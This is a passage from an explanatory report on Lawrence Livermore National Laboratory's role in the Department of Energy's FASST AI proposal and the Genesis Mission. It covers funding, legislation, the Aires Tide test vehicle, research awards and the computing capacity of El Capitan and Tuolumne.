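# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the FASST Proposal and the Genesis Mission

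## The FASST proposal of 2024 and Livermore's part in it

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (Livermore) is a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns it, along with 16 other national laboratories, and a contractor, Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, runs it. Livermore has taken part in two DOE plans to build AI for science, energy and national security. DOE proposed the first, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), in 2024, but Congress never authorized it. The president ordered the second, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025, and it is now under way.

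### The laboratory and its owner

Livermore opened in 1952 and designs nuclear warheads. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so the laboratory's staff now combine old test data with computer simulations and new experiments to judge whether warheads still work. Livermore has some of the world's largest computers to run these simulations.

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance*, a set of briefing papers mostly from 2024, the laboratory had 9,563 employees and received $3.25 billion in fiscal 2024. About $2.1 billion of that came from the weapons office of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the nuclear weapons programme and oversees Livermore. DOE's Office of Science, which funds unclassified research, supplied $97 million, or 3%. The Office of Science oversees other laboratories, such as Argonne,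 near Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, whose computers and instruments outside scientists can apply to use. Any AI programme for the whole department therefore has to serve weapons designers, who mostly cannot publish their work, as well as scientists doing unclassified research.

Both plans centre on foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train once on a broad body of data and then adapt to many tasks; ChatGPT runs on one. During training the model repeatedly predicts missing pieces of the data, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Engineers split the data into small units called tokens and measure the size of a training set in tokens. In his May 2024 slides, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Rick Stevens explained that foundation models are attractive because one model can handle many tasks, including some that nobody trained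 it for. A scientific version would learn from molecular structures, simulation output and instrument readings as well as from papers and code.

### From workshops to a roadmap

FASST grew out of workshops that the laboratories held in 2022 under the joint guidance of the Office of Science and NNSA. Livermore staff and colleagues from other laboratories wrote the resulting report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. Jeremy Thomas (2023) announced it on Livermore's website in *Visionary report unveils ambitious roadmap to harness the power of AI*.

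The report covered six uses of AI, which Jacob Taylor (2023) summarized for a science policy audience in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*. They were foundation models; surrogate models, which learn from the output of computationally demanding simulations and then approximate it with less computing; inverse design, where a researcher specifies the properties a material should have and the model proposes a candidate; the control of complex machines such as particle accelerators; robotic laboratories; and software writing. Some of the examples came from Livermore's line of work, including models that would describe the nuclear stockpile from single atoms up to whole systems, and AI-generated designs as a starting point for new nuclear weapons. The report also conceded that nobody can readily see how such models reach their conclusions, which makes the results hard to validate.

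The laboratories had a practical reason to want a big new programme. Their $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, run jointly by the Office of Science and NNSA to deliver the first US computers capable of 10^18 operations a second, was about to end, and an advisory committee warned that anxious staff might leave for industry. The people making the scientific case for the AI effort therefore had an institutional stake in it, though that doesn't make the case wrong. Stevens, who heads the computing directorate at Argonne and was a lead organizer of the report, told the same committee that the effort could be several times larger than the exascale project. He had also taken part in a briefing for the whole Senate that July. The committee's chair, Dan Reed, thought only emergency money outside the regular budget could pay for the effort, since Congress had just capped spending, and his doubt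 about the regular budget turned out to be well founded.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, told DOE to work with outside partners on foundation models for science, energy and security, but provided no new money. DOE headquarters launched FASST on 7 May 2024 at an exhibition in Washington. As Axios reported in *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", and said something similar was already happening in fusion research at Livermore. He thus presented Livermore as an example of what AI could do. Turk and Helena Fu, director of DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, presented the programme, and both worked at headquarters.

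Headquarters continued to lead FASST through the rest of the year. On 16 July it published a roadmap and set the goal of building "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems" with all 17 laboratories (Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Fu's office then published a notice asking the public for advice on the plan by 11 November (Department of Energy, 2024).

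Companies were spending far more than DOE on such models, but Fu argued that FASST would take on problems in which they would not or could not invest. The American Institute of Physics report *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) quotes Stevens as saying of private firms and science, "they can't afford to do it". But his own examples of scientific models include MatterGen, which Microsoft built to design materials, and DOE had just worked with Microsoft on a battery material that needs 70% less lithium. The argument for government models is much stronger for classified data, which a company cannot simply collect and train on, and that would seem to favour a laboratory like Livermore. However, Divyansh Kaushik, a policy consultant, warned Axios that a model trained on secrets gives an adversary a single place from which to steal them.

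### The four pillars and the schedule

DOE organized FASST around data, computing, models and applications. Stevens's slides are the fullest public account of what each part was supposed to produce, although he called the plan a sketch.

The data pillar would have turned hundreds of petabytes of scientific records into training material. Stevens set a target of 1,000 trillion tokens over five years. By his figures, GPT-4 and Llama 3, two leading models of the time, had each trained on about 15 trillion. He divided the total by field, including 100 trillion tokens for fusion energy and 35 trillion for chemistry. He also warned that this work could delay everything else if it ran late.

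The computing pillar was to include new machines dedicated to AI, because training the models could otherwise "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers.

With those two in place, DOE would train about a dozen foundation models, each for a broad field. Stevens gave 11 examples, including models for materials and chemistry, biology, the electric grid and nuclear security, and estimated that each would take around 100 people to develop and evaluate. He showed the open-science and national-security models being trained separately. In the last pillar, applications, teams would adapt the models to particular jobs. For example, one group might use a chemistry model to look for energy storage materials, while another might use the same model to look for materials that survive radiation inside a fusion reactor.

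The schedule in Stevens's slides ran from fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, to fiscal 2030. The hubs are the sites that would have deployed and supported the models.

| Fiscal year | AI hubs | Foundation models | Applications | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 9 | 6 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 20,000 |

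This would have required about 2,000 additional staff, mostly for what Stevens considered engineering rather than research. The figures are not entirely consistent. Stevens listed 60 applications for the final year, but elsewhere in the slides he referred to hundreds to thousands of uses for the models. AIP also reported him saying that DOE should be ready to serve about 200,000 researchers a day, ten times the last figure in the table. The slides do not assign a hub to any laboratory.

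The plan also had no stated cost. Stevens said only that it would fit within the $32 billion a year that a bipartisan Senate group had proposed for all non-defence AI research. The only firm figure was DOE's request of $455 million for all AI-related projects in fiscal 2025, 53% more than it had spent in 2023. Kaushik thought FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years, and a former congressional staff member told Axios that the laboratories had discussed sums of that size.

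### The Department of Energy AI Act

The day after the roadmap appeared, Brian Dabbs (2024) pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* that most of the money had to come from Congress. Senator Joe Manchin, with Senator Lisa Murkowski, had already introduced S. 4664 on 10 July 2024. The first version of that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have written FASST into law with the same four components and authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, $12 billion in all. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money in separate laws.

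The bill required DOE to set up at least eight AI research and development centres, each inside a national laboratory. Laboratories would have applied for them, and DOE would have chosen on merit. Each centre would have received at least $30 million a year for five to seven years, with possible renewal. Eight centres at the minimum rate come to $240 million a year, a tenth of the authorized total, so DOE could have distributed most of the money in other ways. At least another tenth was for education and training. The bill also required DOE to hire and train at least 500 researchers, a quarter of the number Stevens had in mind, and to run a programme to evaluate the risks of AI. DOE's strategic plan had to be consistent with the 2023 workshop report, which came from the laboratories' own planning.

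The Senate energy committee kept the structure of FASST but took out most of the money, leaving its funding to later decisions. It advanced the bill on 19 November, according to AIP's tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), and two days later Manchin reported it to the full Senate with a replacement text. The second printing of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) shows the old wording struck through. The new text drops the $2.4 billion a year, the $30 million minimum for each centre and the tenth for education. It keeps the eight centres, the competition and the 500 researchers. The committee added that, as far as practicable, at least one centre should work on applied energy and DOE should consider geographic diversity when choosing. The only remaining authorization of funds, for "such sums as may be necessary", is for a new section on counterintelligence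 checks of foreign visitors to the laboratories.

Neither version names a laboratory to host a centre, so Livermore would have had to apply like any other laboratory. The two preferences that the committee added did not obviously help a weapons laboratory in California.

The bill was placed on the Senate calendar on 21 November 2024, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A separate House bill on AI research at DOE, reproduced in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), did not become law either.

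Congress did not fill the gap through regular budgets. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that Congress held most accounts in DOE's spending bill at their 2024 level for fiscal 2025, which left little room for the increase DOE had requested. DOE could still pay for AI out of its existing programmes, and it got some new money from H.R. 1, the large budget law of 2025. The Department of Energy's *HR1 FY2025 AI investments* lists awards to researchers at many laboratories for individual projects, which are far smaller in scale than a dozen foundation models and 12 hubs. Several look like small pieces of the data pillar, such as a framework for preparing accelerator data at the Thomas Jefferson laboratory in Virginia and tools for searching collider data at Brookhaven in New York. One award went to Derek Mariscal of Livermore for digital twins (computer models that stay in step with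 a physical system) of fusion power plants.

### What Livermore did for FASST

Livermore's most visible contribution was advocacy, most of it by Brian Spears, who led the laboratory's AI strategy and directed its AI Innovation Incubator, which arranges partnerships with technology companies. He later became technical director of the Genesis Mission, according to his biography in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Brian Spears PhD*. During 2024 he presented FASST in a talk to fusion researchers and on podcasts, including AI or Not's *Brian Spears and Pamela Isom* and PodRocket's *AI, Fusion, and National Security with Lawrence Livermore's Brian Spears*.

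On *AI or Not*, Spears described the same programme as Stevens, with the same four parts and about a dozen large models. His staffing estimate was slightly lower, at least 1,000 new people and perhaps 2,000. He also discussed Livermore's experience with fusion. In December 2022 the laboratory's National Ignition Facility became the first laser to get more energy out of a fusion target than it had put in. Spears, a deputy leader of the modelling team, said that before the shot an AI model combining simulations with experimental data had given a better than 50% chance of success, compared with 5% or less for earlier experiments. The model then correctly predicted the results of the next half dozen attempts. Developing it took six to eight years, hundreds of thousands of simulations and a great deal of unglamorous work to connect data formats, training and evaluation. Spears used this history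 to explain why FASST would need so many people.

The fusion result is good evidence that AI can help with hard physics, but weaker evidence for FASST. Livermore's team had built a specialized model for one kind of experiment, whereas FASST was a bet that very large, general models would do the same for whole fields. In 2024 nobody had shown that at scale.

Spears also argued that whichever country gets slightly ahead in AI is likely to "take off quickly and be forever ahead", so the United States would face permanent disadvantage if China got ahead first. He offered no evidence on the podcast that the lead would be permanent. Stevens's slides from the same period are, if anything, evidence against this, since he observed that Meta's forthcoming Llama 3 model was already close to OpenAI's best and that developers were getting the same capability out of ever smaller models. A lead that a competitor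 can close within months is not permanent, though it may still be worth having.

Spears's talk, *Frontier AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST)*, had the narrower purpose of telling fusion scientists how the programme's methods could serve them, mainly through digital twins and automated laboratories. In the abstract, he credited DOE with building the initiative and claimed no special role in it for Livermore.

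The laboratory's briefing papers are more reserved than its spokesman's comments. A paper of 22 November 2024, the day after the bill reached the Senate calendar, covers Livermore's programme for joining AI to simulation and experiment. It refers to a time when DOE "considers significant large-scale AI investments", without naming FASST, and says the programme will keep the laboratory's AI work focused on national security. The uses of AI described in the papers include predicting fusion shots, designing high explosives and catching defects in parts for the stockpile. Livermore was already doing this work, and none of it depended on FASST going ahead.

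Livermore staff helped write the 2023 report, and Spears said that "we" had recently met software and hardware companies to discuss how to build frontier models for science. He did not say who had convened the meeting. The public record shows little else about Livermore's part in the planning. AIP described Stevens as one of the initiative's architects, and he briefed senators and set out the yearly targets. He used AuroraGPT, an Argonne project with eight working groups, as an example of how a laboratory might organize the building of a foundation model.

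## The Genesis Mission and Livermore's work in it

On 24 November 2025, ten months after the FASST bill lapsed, President Trump created the Genesis Mission by signing Executive Order 14363. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It instructs DOE to train foundation models on the government's scientific data and to build AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to test hypotheses and run parts of the research process. The aims include faster discovery, stronger national security and a better return on research spending.

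A president can direct agencies by executive order but cannot give them money, and much of this order applies only as far as Congress provides funds. Genesis therefore began with the same budget gap as FASST, but DOE could start without waiting for a new law.

### Who leads the mission

The energy secretary is responsible for the work inside DOE, while the president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The order lets the secretary appoint someone to run the mission day to day. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, has that job, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

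The technical director is Brian Spears, the Livermore physicist who promoted FASST in 2024. In the abstract of a talk at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he says the mission aims to double the productivity of research and development and to respond to new challenges faster than US adversaries can. The productivity target is not in the order. DOE added it later, and Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, gives the time limit as a decade. DOE repeated the goal in July 2026 without explaining how it would measure scientific productivity, so it is hard to know what would count as success.

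Spears, who is from Livermore, has a large say in how the mission works because of his post. But the mission is a programme for all of DOE, and his post does not entitle Livermore to any particular share of the work.

### The platform, compared with FASST

The order's central requirement is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that DOE must build and operate. It has to provide six things:

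- supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- AI agents and other tools for analysis;
- simulation and design software;
- foundation models for different scientific fields;
- access to data, including companies' proprietary data and synthetic data from simulations;
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

The idea is to join these into a loop. For example, a team looking for a new alloy might have an agent propose candidates, test them in simulation, send the best to a robotic laboratory and use the results to improve the model. Livermore already has equipment for the last part. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 describes a platform that designs, makes and tests alloy samples without human intervention (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Spears's abstract lists Workbench, a common user environment, among the next things the mission will deliver.

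Genesis retains all four of FASST's pillars. Data, computing and models appear almost unchanged, while the applications pillar becomes a list of national challenges. The main additions are AI agents and the automated laboratories and factories. Robotic laboratories featured in the 2023 workshop report but were not a pillar of their own. Genesis also extends to other federal agencies, whereas FASST was a DOE programme.

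The order leaves out most of FASST's numbers and sets no target for hubs, staff or models. It has no equivalent of the Senate bill's eight competitively chosen centres or of the bill's programme to evaluate the risks of AI, although it has rules on cybersecurity and on vetting users. Neither plan assigned Livermore a role by name.

### Which deadlines DOE met

The order set five main deadlines in the first nine months.

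| Deadline | Task for DOE | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | List at least 20 national challenges | Done by mid-March; exact date unconfirmed |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify available computers, storage and networks | Unconfirmed |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more | Unconfirmed |
| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Unconfirmed |
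| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge | Probably |

Most of these tasks are internal, and the order does not require DOE to publish the results. The list of challenges existed by 17 March, when DOE invited proposals on more than 20 of them, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026).

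The evidence that DOE met its deadlines is strongest for the last one, which only required it to "seek to demonstrate" a working version of the platform. In June, NNSA presented a test vehicle called Aires Tide as the platform's first tangible demonstration. A month later, DOE promised the winners of its first research awards access to the platform's agents, models and supercomputers. A first annual report on the platform was due on 24 November 2026, but it goes to the president rather than the public.

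### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped vehicle for measuring the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, developed it with Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design warheads, and with the Kansas City National Security Campus, a factory for weapon components.

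The team began by connecting an AI model to the engineers' simulation software. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, explained the method in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. An engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in a certain place without overheating as the vehicle passes through the atmosphere. The AI simulates possible structures, compares the results and presents several options. Engineers would otherwise have to create and evaluate each case by hand.

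The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure, place sensors and power connections, and improve its resistance to heat and stress, according to Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026). Livermore used AI to optimize the payload and contributed modelling and simulation, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. SIGNAL Media reported that Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer did all the modelling of heat flow and vibration. The AI included a commercial model that the laboratories ran on classified computers.

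The team printed a first prototype from carbon fibre composite in January 2026. They made the final version, which is 11 feet tall, from Inconel, a nickel alloy that withstands high temperatures. A laser fused metal powder layer by layer to form seven pieces of the cone, nested inside one another so that the printer could make them all at once. Printing took less than six days.

After wind tunnel tests at Sandia, the team flew two smaller versions in May at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. A hydrogen balloon carried each one to about 32,000 feet and dropped it. Sensors recorded shock and vibration, and the team recovered one of the two vehicles. NNSA (2026) called both flights successful.

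The drops were a much gentler test than a real flight. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres a second, while the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres a second. The drops could show that the vehicle was stable and its instruments worked, but not that it would survive the heat of re-entry.

Sandia Lab News says that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, nearly five times faster than the usual time of about two years. NNSA says the process was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than traditional manufacturing. Neither announcement gives the underlying costs, explains the comparison in enough detail to check it, or separates the time saved by AI from the time saved by printing. Sandia Lab News attributes a significant part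 of the savings to printing all the pieces together, which doesn't depend on AI. The speed-up is probably real, but it is weak evidence for how much AI contributed.

Work on Aires Tide started the month before the president signed the order, which also complicates NNSA's description of the project as a product of Genesis. It may be fairer to say that the laboratories were already moving in this direction and the mission adopted the project. Turner told SIGNAL Media that one of the main difficulties was sharing design files between sites, the kind of problem a common platform should solve.

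NNSA has much larger ambitions for the method. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, its administrator, Williams (2026), wrote that Genesis would help to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production. He wants the United States to be able to field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly, and argues that this would discourage rivals from introducing new weapons. Rivals could just as well respond by trying to develop weapons faster, and Williams offers little evidence that they wouldn't. Aires Tide is only a demonstrator, and Sandia does not plan to produce it. It is also far simpler than a warhead, which Williams acknowledges takes years to develop.

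### Livermore's research projects

Livermore's other work for Genesis is mostly unclassified science. DOE's March call for proposals offered $293 million in two phases. Phase I gives small teams $500,000 to $750,000 each over nine months to show that an AI method can work, according to Granted AI's *$293 Million to Merge AI With National Science*. Phase II supports larger projects by several institutions, and DOE will end Phase I projects it does not select to continue.

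The Department of Energy (DOE) announced the first 278 projects selected for the Genesis Mission on 22 July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four (DOE, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. Selection only allowed the teams to begin negotiating, and DOE could still withdraw before paying anything.

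Livermore leads ten Phase I projects, less than 4% of the total, and contributes to 19 others. It leads more than the other weapons laboratories. Los Alamos leads seven and Sandia leads six, according to Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*.

DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site, published a list of the ten. Three of them show the range.

In **laser-plasma acceleration**, an intense laser pulse passes through a plasma (a gas of free electrons and ions), pushing electrons aside and leaving a wave behind it. Other electrons can ride this wave and gain energy over a much shorter distance than in an ordinary accelerator. To keep the laser focused, physicists first form a channel in the plasma that is less dense in the middle and guides light like an optical fibre. Small changes in the channel affect the resulting electron beam. Livermore's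 project, which Berkeley Lab lists among its partnerships, will build digital twins that link how the channel forms to how the beam behaves, then use AI to look for better settings.

**Fusion targets.** In laser fusion, the target's tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel must collapse almost evenly from all sides. Small defects grow during the collapse and can ruin the shot, so manufacturers must make targets with extreme precision. This project will use AI to process data from the 3D printing of targets. Livermore has an interest in the work because its National Ignition Facility uses such targets, and a commercial fusion plant would need a very large supply.

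**Software performance.** Livermore wants to use AI to characterize a scientific program's performance directly from its binary, the file of computer instructions that a compiler produces from the programmers' source code. This would be useful when the source code is unavailable and could help a computing centre decide which machine suits a job.

The remaining seven projects cover particle detectors, materials for computing, atmospheric models, laser experiments that AI agents help run, proteins that contain metals, quantum devices and cosmology. The cosmology project will analyse data from the Rubin Observatory, whose camera has lenses that Livermore designed. The published descriptions of the ten projects do not mention weapons.

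DOE made another 18 awards on 8 October: 12 in Phase II, worth $159 million in all, and six in Phase I. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) puts the year's total at 297, one more than the two rounds add up to. Livermore does not appear to lead any of the new projects. Universities, a fusion company and two other national laboratories, Fermilab and Berkeley, lead at least nine of the 12 in Phase II. Livermore's own summary still gave its total as ten after the announcement, although the laboratory may not have updated it.

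### The money

The $5 billion usually given as the size of Genesis is the sum that about 15 federal agencies have committed, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). It is neither a DOE budget nor the value of the research awards. News coverage made this easy to miss. For example, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) mentions the $5 billion and the 278 projects together. Companies have committed another $2.5 billion, but much of that is computing time and access to models rather than cash.

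The awards are much smaller. If Granted AI's range is right, the July and October rounds come to at least $350 million, more than the $293 million in the original call. DOE must then have added money or be counting on future budgets.

DOE has not published Livermore's share. Ten Phase I awards would total $5 million to $7.5 million, part of which may go to partners. The higher figure is about 0.2% of the laboratory's yearly income. Livermore's work on Aires Tide, its part in the 19 other projects and the use of its computers would add to this, but nobody has published figures for them.

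Congress has been reluctant to pay for more. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. In November 2026 the Senate's appropriations committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, about a fifth of the yearly sum in the first FASST bill. Later that month Congress had still not passed the budget, and DOE was operating at its 2026 funding level under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding", and that a programme meant to last a decade could not succeed at the intended scale without Congress.

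The shortage of new money led to a dispute over existing research funds. Reports alleged that Gil's office was diverting them to Genesis, which he denied in his interview with Zhang. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. If a physics programme pays for a physics project that uses AI, DOE can fairly say the money stayed in physics, but a physicist who lost out because their proposal did not involve AI could fairly disagree. A new programme cannot grow within a flat budget without taking money that could have paid for something else. To settle how much has moved, DOE would need to publish which accounts paid for the awards and what those accounts funded before.

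### Objections from Tri-Valley CAREs

The most detailed criticism of Livermore's part in Genesis comes from Tri-Valley CAREs, a local group that monitors the laboratory. The group concludes that most of Livermore's AI work must relate to weapons, because nuclear weapons activities account for roughly 89% of the laboratory's funding request for fiscal 2027. The share was about 65% of all the money Livermore received in 2024, but the two figures probably don't cover the same funding, since Livermore also does paid work for other agencies.

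The ten awards look like a counterexample, but Tri-Valley CAREs replies that even basic science can strengthen the staff, facilities and models that Livermore uses for weapons. This argument is convincing for fusion targets, because the National Ignition Facility also supports weapons research, but much less convincing for cosmology.

The group's stronger argument is about safety. DOE has described using AI to help with safety paperwork, production planning and experiment scheduling at nuclear sites. An AI system that relies on an outdated record or summarizes a requirement incorrectly could leave workers without the right protective equipment. Managers might also use it to run more experiments than staff, maintenance schedules or waste facilities can support. For now these are only reasons for caution, because Tri-Valley CAREs cites no case of either problem at Livermore.

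It also worries that the work will be harder for the public to scrutinize. Residents rely on safety analyses, environmental documents and meeting records, but AI-assisted decisions may depend on classified data or a contractor's software. The group wants DOE and Livermore to disclose each project's funding, location, partners, links to weapons programmes and any new demand for electricity and water. For high-risk work, it asks for clear rules on when staff may use AI, independent checks, records of uncertainty and someone accountable for mistakes.

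Livermore and NNSA agree with the general principle. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, says the laboratory is ensuring that AI tools are "deployed responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact". Livermore says human experts guide and validate the work of its experimental system of agents for running supercomputer programs. Williams writes that AI may help decision-makers in the weapons programme but cannot take over their judgement or responsibility, and that only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons.

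These statements do not provide the specific rules the group requested. They leave open who must check an AI-written safety document and how closely. This matters more for paperwork than for hardware, because the Aires Tide engineers could choose one of the AI's designs, build it and test it by dropping it from a balloon, while a mistake in a safety review may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

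## The supercomputers that both plans rely on

FASST and Genesis both need computers that can train large AI models and run them for thousands of scientists. Livermore has DOE's fastest machine, El Capitan, but it mainly runs nuclear weapons simulations, and most scientists cannot use it.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

El Capitan cost $600 million, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it around AMD MI300A chips, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* puts their number at 44,544. Each chip combines ordinary processor cores with a graphics processor (GPU), which does many simple calculations at once and so suits both physics simulations and AI. The two parts share one pool of memory, so programs don't spend time copying data between them.

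The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations. El Capitan reached 1.809 exaflops while drawing 29.7 megawatts, according to TOP500 (2026). It held first place from November 2024 until June 2026, when LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, entered the list at 2.198 exaflops. El Capitan was still second in November 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

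El Capitan is in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility and mainly serves NNSA's weapons simulation programme. Data Center Dynamics reported in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to get 200 petaflops Tuolumne supercomputer* that the plan was to use it "nearly exclusively" for maintaining the stockpile. Some outside scientists got time on it before it switched to classified work. One team ran calculations of nuclear forces on the full machine for six hours, then had to move to Tuolumne, its unclassified sibling, according to *Using Exascale Computing to Explain the Delicate Balance of Nuclear Forces* (2025).

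Tuolumne uses the same chips but is a tenth of the size, with 4,608 of them and a theoretical peak of 0.289 exaflops. It entered the TOP500 in tenth place in November 2024. The weapons programme shares it with a biology programme and with Livermore's general research computing. Researchers compete for time on the laboratory's general systems, and outside collaborators can buy it, according to the laboratory's *LC facilities resources*. The laboratory's published usage rules allow a standard job on Tuolumne to use up to 256 of its 1,152 nodes (individual computers with four chips each) for 24 hours.

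### Why an "AI exaflop" is different

An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, but the work each operation takes depends on the precision of the numbers. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Physics simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. AI training can use 16-bit numbers (about three digits) or even 8-bit ones, and a chip can process far more of these each second. An "AI exaflop" usually means 10^18 of these low-precision operations a second.

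El Capitan therefore has several ratings:

| Type of arithmetic | Exaflops |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, measured | 1.81 |
| 64-bit, theoretical peak | 2.82 |
| Mixed precision, measured | 16.7 |
| 16-bit, theoretical peak | 43.7 |
| 8-bit, theoretical peak | 87.4 |

The 16-bit and 8-bit peaks are the speed of one chip, as listed in AMD's data sheet, multiplied by the number of chips. Real programs run slower. AMD also lists speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, where the chip skips some of the zeros. Using the sparse speeds, El Capitan's 8-bit peak is 175 exaflops, almost 100 times its TOP500 score.

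TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine scored 7.92 exaflops on the mixed-precision test, less than half of El Capitan's score. In this test, a computer does most of the work at low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. So LineShine is probably much worse than El Capitan for AI, even though it beats El Capitan on the main list.

### FASST's computing targets

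Stevens wanted DOE to have 20 AI exaflops in fiscal 2026, 100 in 2027, 200 in 2028, 500 in 2029 and 1,000 in 2030. He does not define an AI exaflop in his slides. If he meant 16-bit arithmetic, El Capitan's theoretical peak is already twice the first target. But he wanted the new machines to be "distinct from general HPC" (high-performance computing), so El Capitan would not have counted.

The 2030 target is equivalent to about 23 El Capitans at 16-bit precision. Stevens hoped to run that much computing on 100 megawatts, which would require hardware about seven times as energy-efficient as El Capitan. If he meant 8-bit arithmetic, both figures would be half as large. At one stage he wanted 200 AI exaflops for training models at a few sites and another 200, spread over about ten sites, for running the trained models.

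To show how much computing a leading model needs, Stevens used the example of 10 exaflops for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is:

10^19 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 operations

This is just under 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above that level to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

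The same sum for El Capitan needs an assumption about utilization, the share of its peak speed that the machine achieves in practice. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, which would be a good result, El Capitan would sustain about 17.5 exaflops:

0.4 × 4.37 × 10^19 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days

It would pass the old reporting threshold after 66 days. At 20% utilization, it would take 132.

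Stevens's slides include a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model). By that rule, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has about 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, needed 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which El Capitan could do in about 24 days. Companies have built much larger computing clusters since Llama 3 came out in 2024, but they rarely publish the size of their training runs, so a precise comparison with a 2026 model isn't possible. A run ten times the size of Llama 3's would take all of El Capitan about eight months.

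If each of FASST's dozen or so models a year were the size of Llama 3, training them would occupy El Capitan for around 285 days, not counting failed runs and experiments. This supports Stevens's view that FASST needed machines of its own.

### Where Genesis gets its computing

Genesis combines the laboratories' existing computers, new ones built in partnership with companies, and commercial cloud computing, but it has no equivalent of the 1,000-exaflop target. DOE and its suppliers announced several of the new machines in October 2025, a month before the president signed the order.

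| Laboratory | Existing machines | Announced in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | El Capitan and Tuolumne (AMD), Matrix (Nvidia) | None |
| Argonne | Aurora (Intel) | Solstice and Equinox (Nvidia, with Oracle) |
| Oak Ridge | Frontier (AMD) | Lux and Discovery (AMD, with HPE) |
| Los Alamos | Venado (Nvidia) | Mission and Vision (Nvidia, with HPE) |

The plan for Solstice alone called for 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than twice the number of chips in El Capitan. All the new AI hardware in that round was going elsewhere, and Livermore mainly contributes machines it already had.

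The mission's industry partners provide cloud computing. In his slides, *A National Security AI Platform*, Peer-Timo Bremer, who directs Livermore's AI Innovation Incubator, says their contributions include cloud credits, hardware, engineers' time and use of their most advanced models. The two people in charge of infrastructure for Genesis come from Oak Ridge and Sandia. Stevens is now the mission's deputy technical director, under Spears.

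### Livermore's National Security AI Platform

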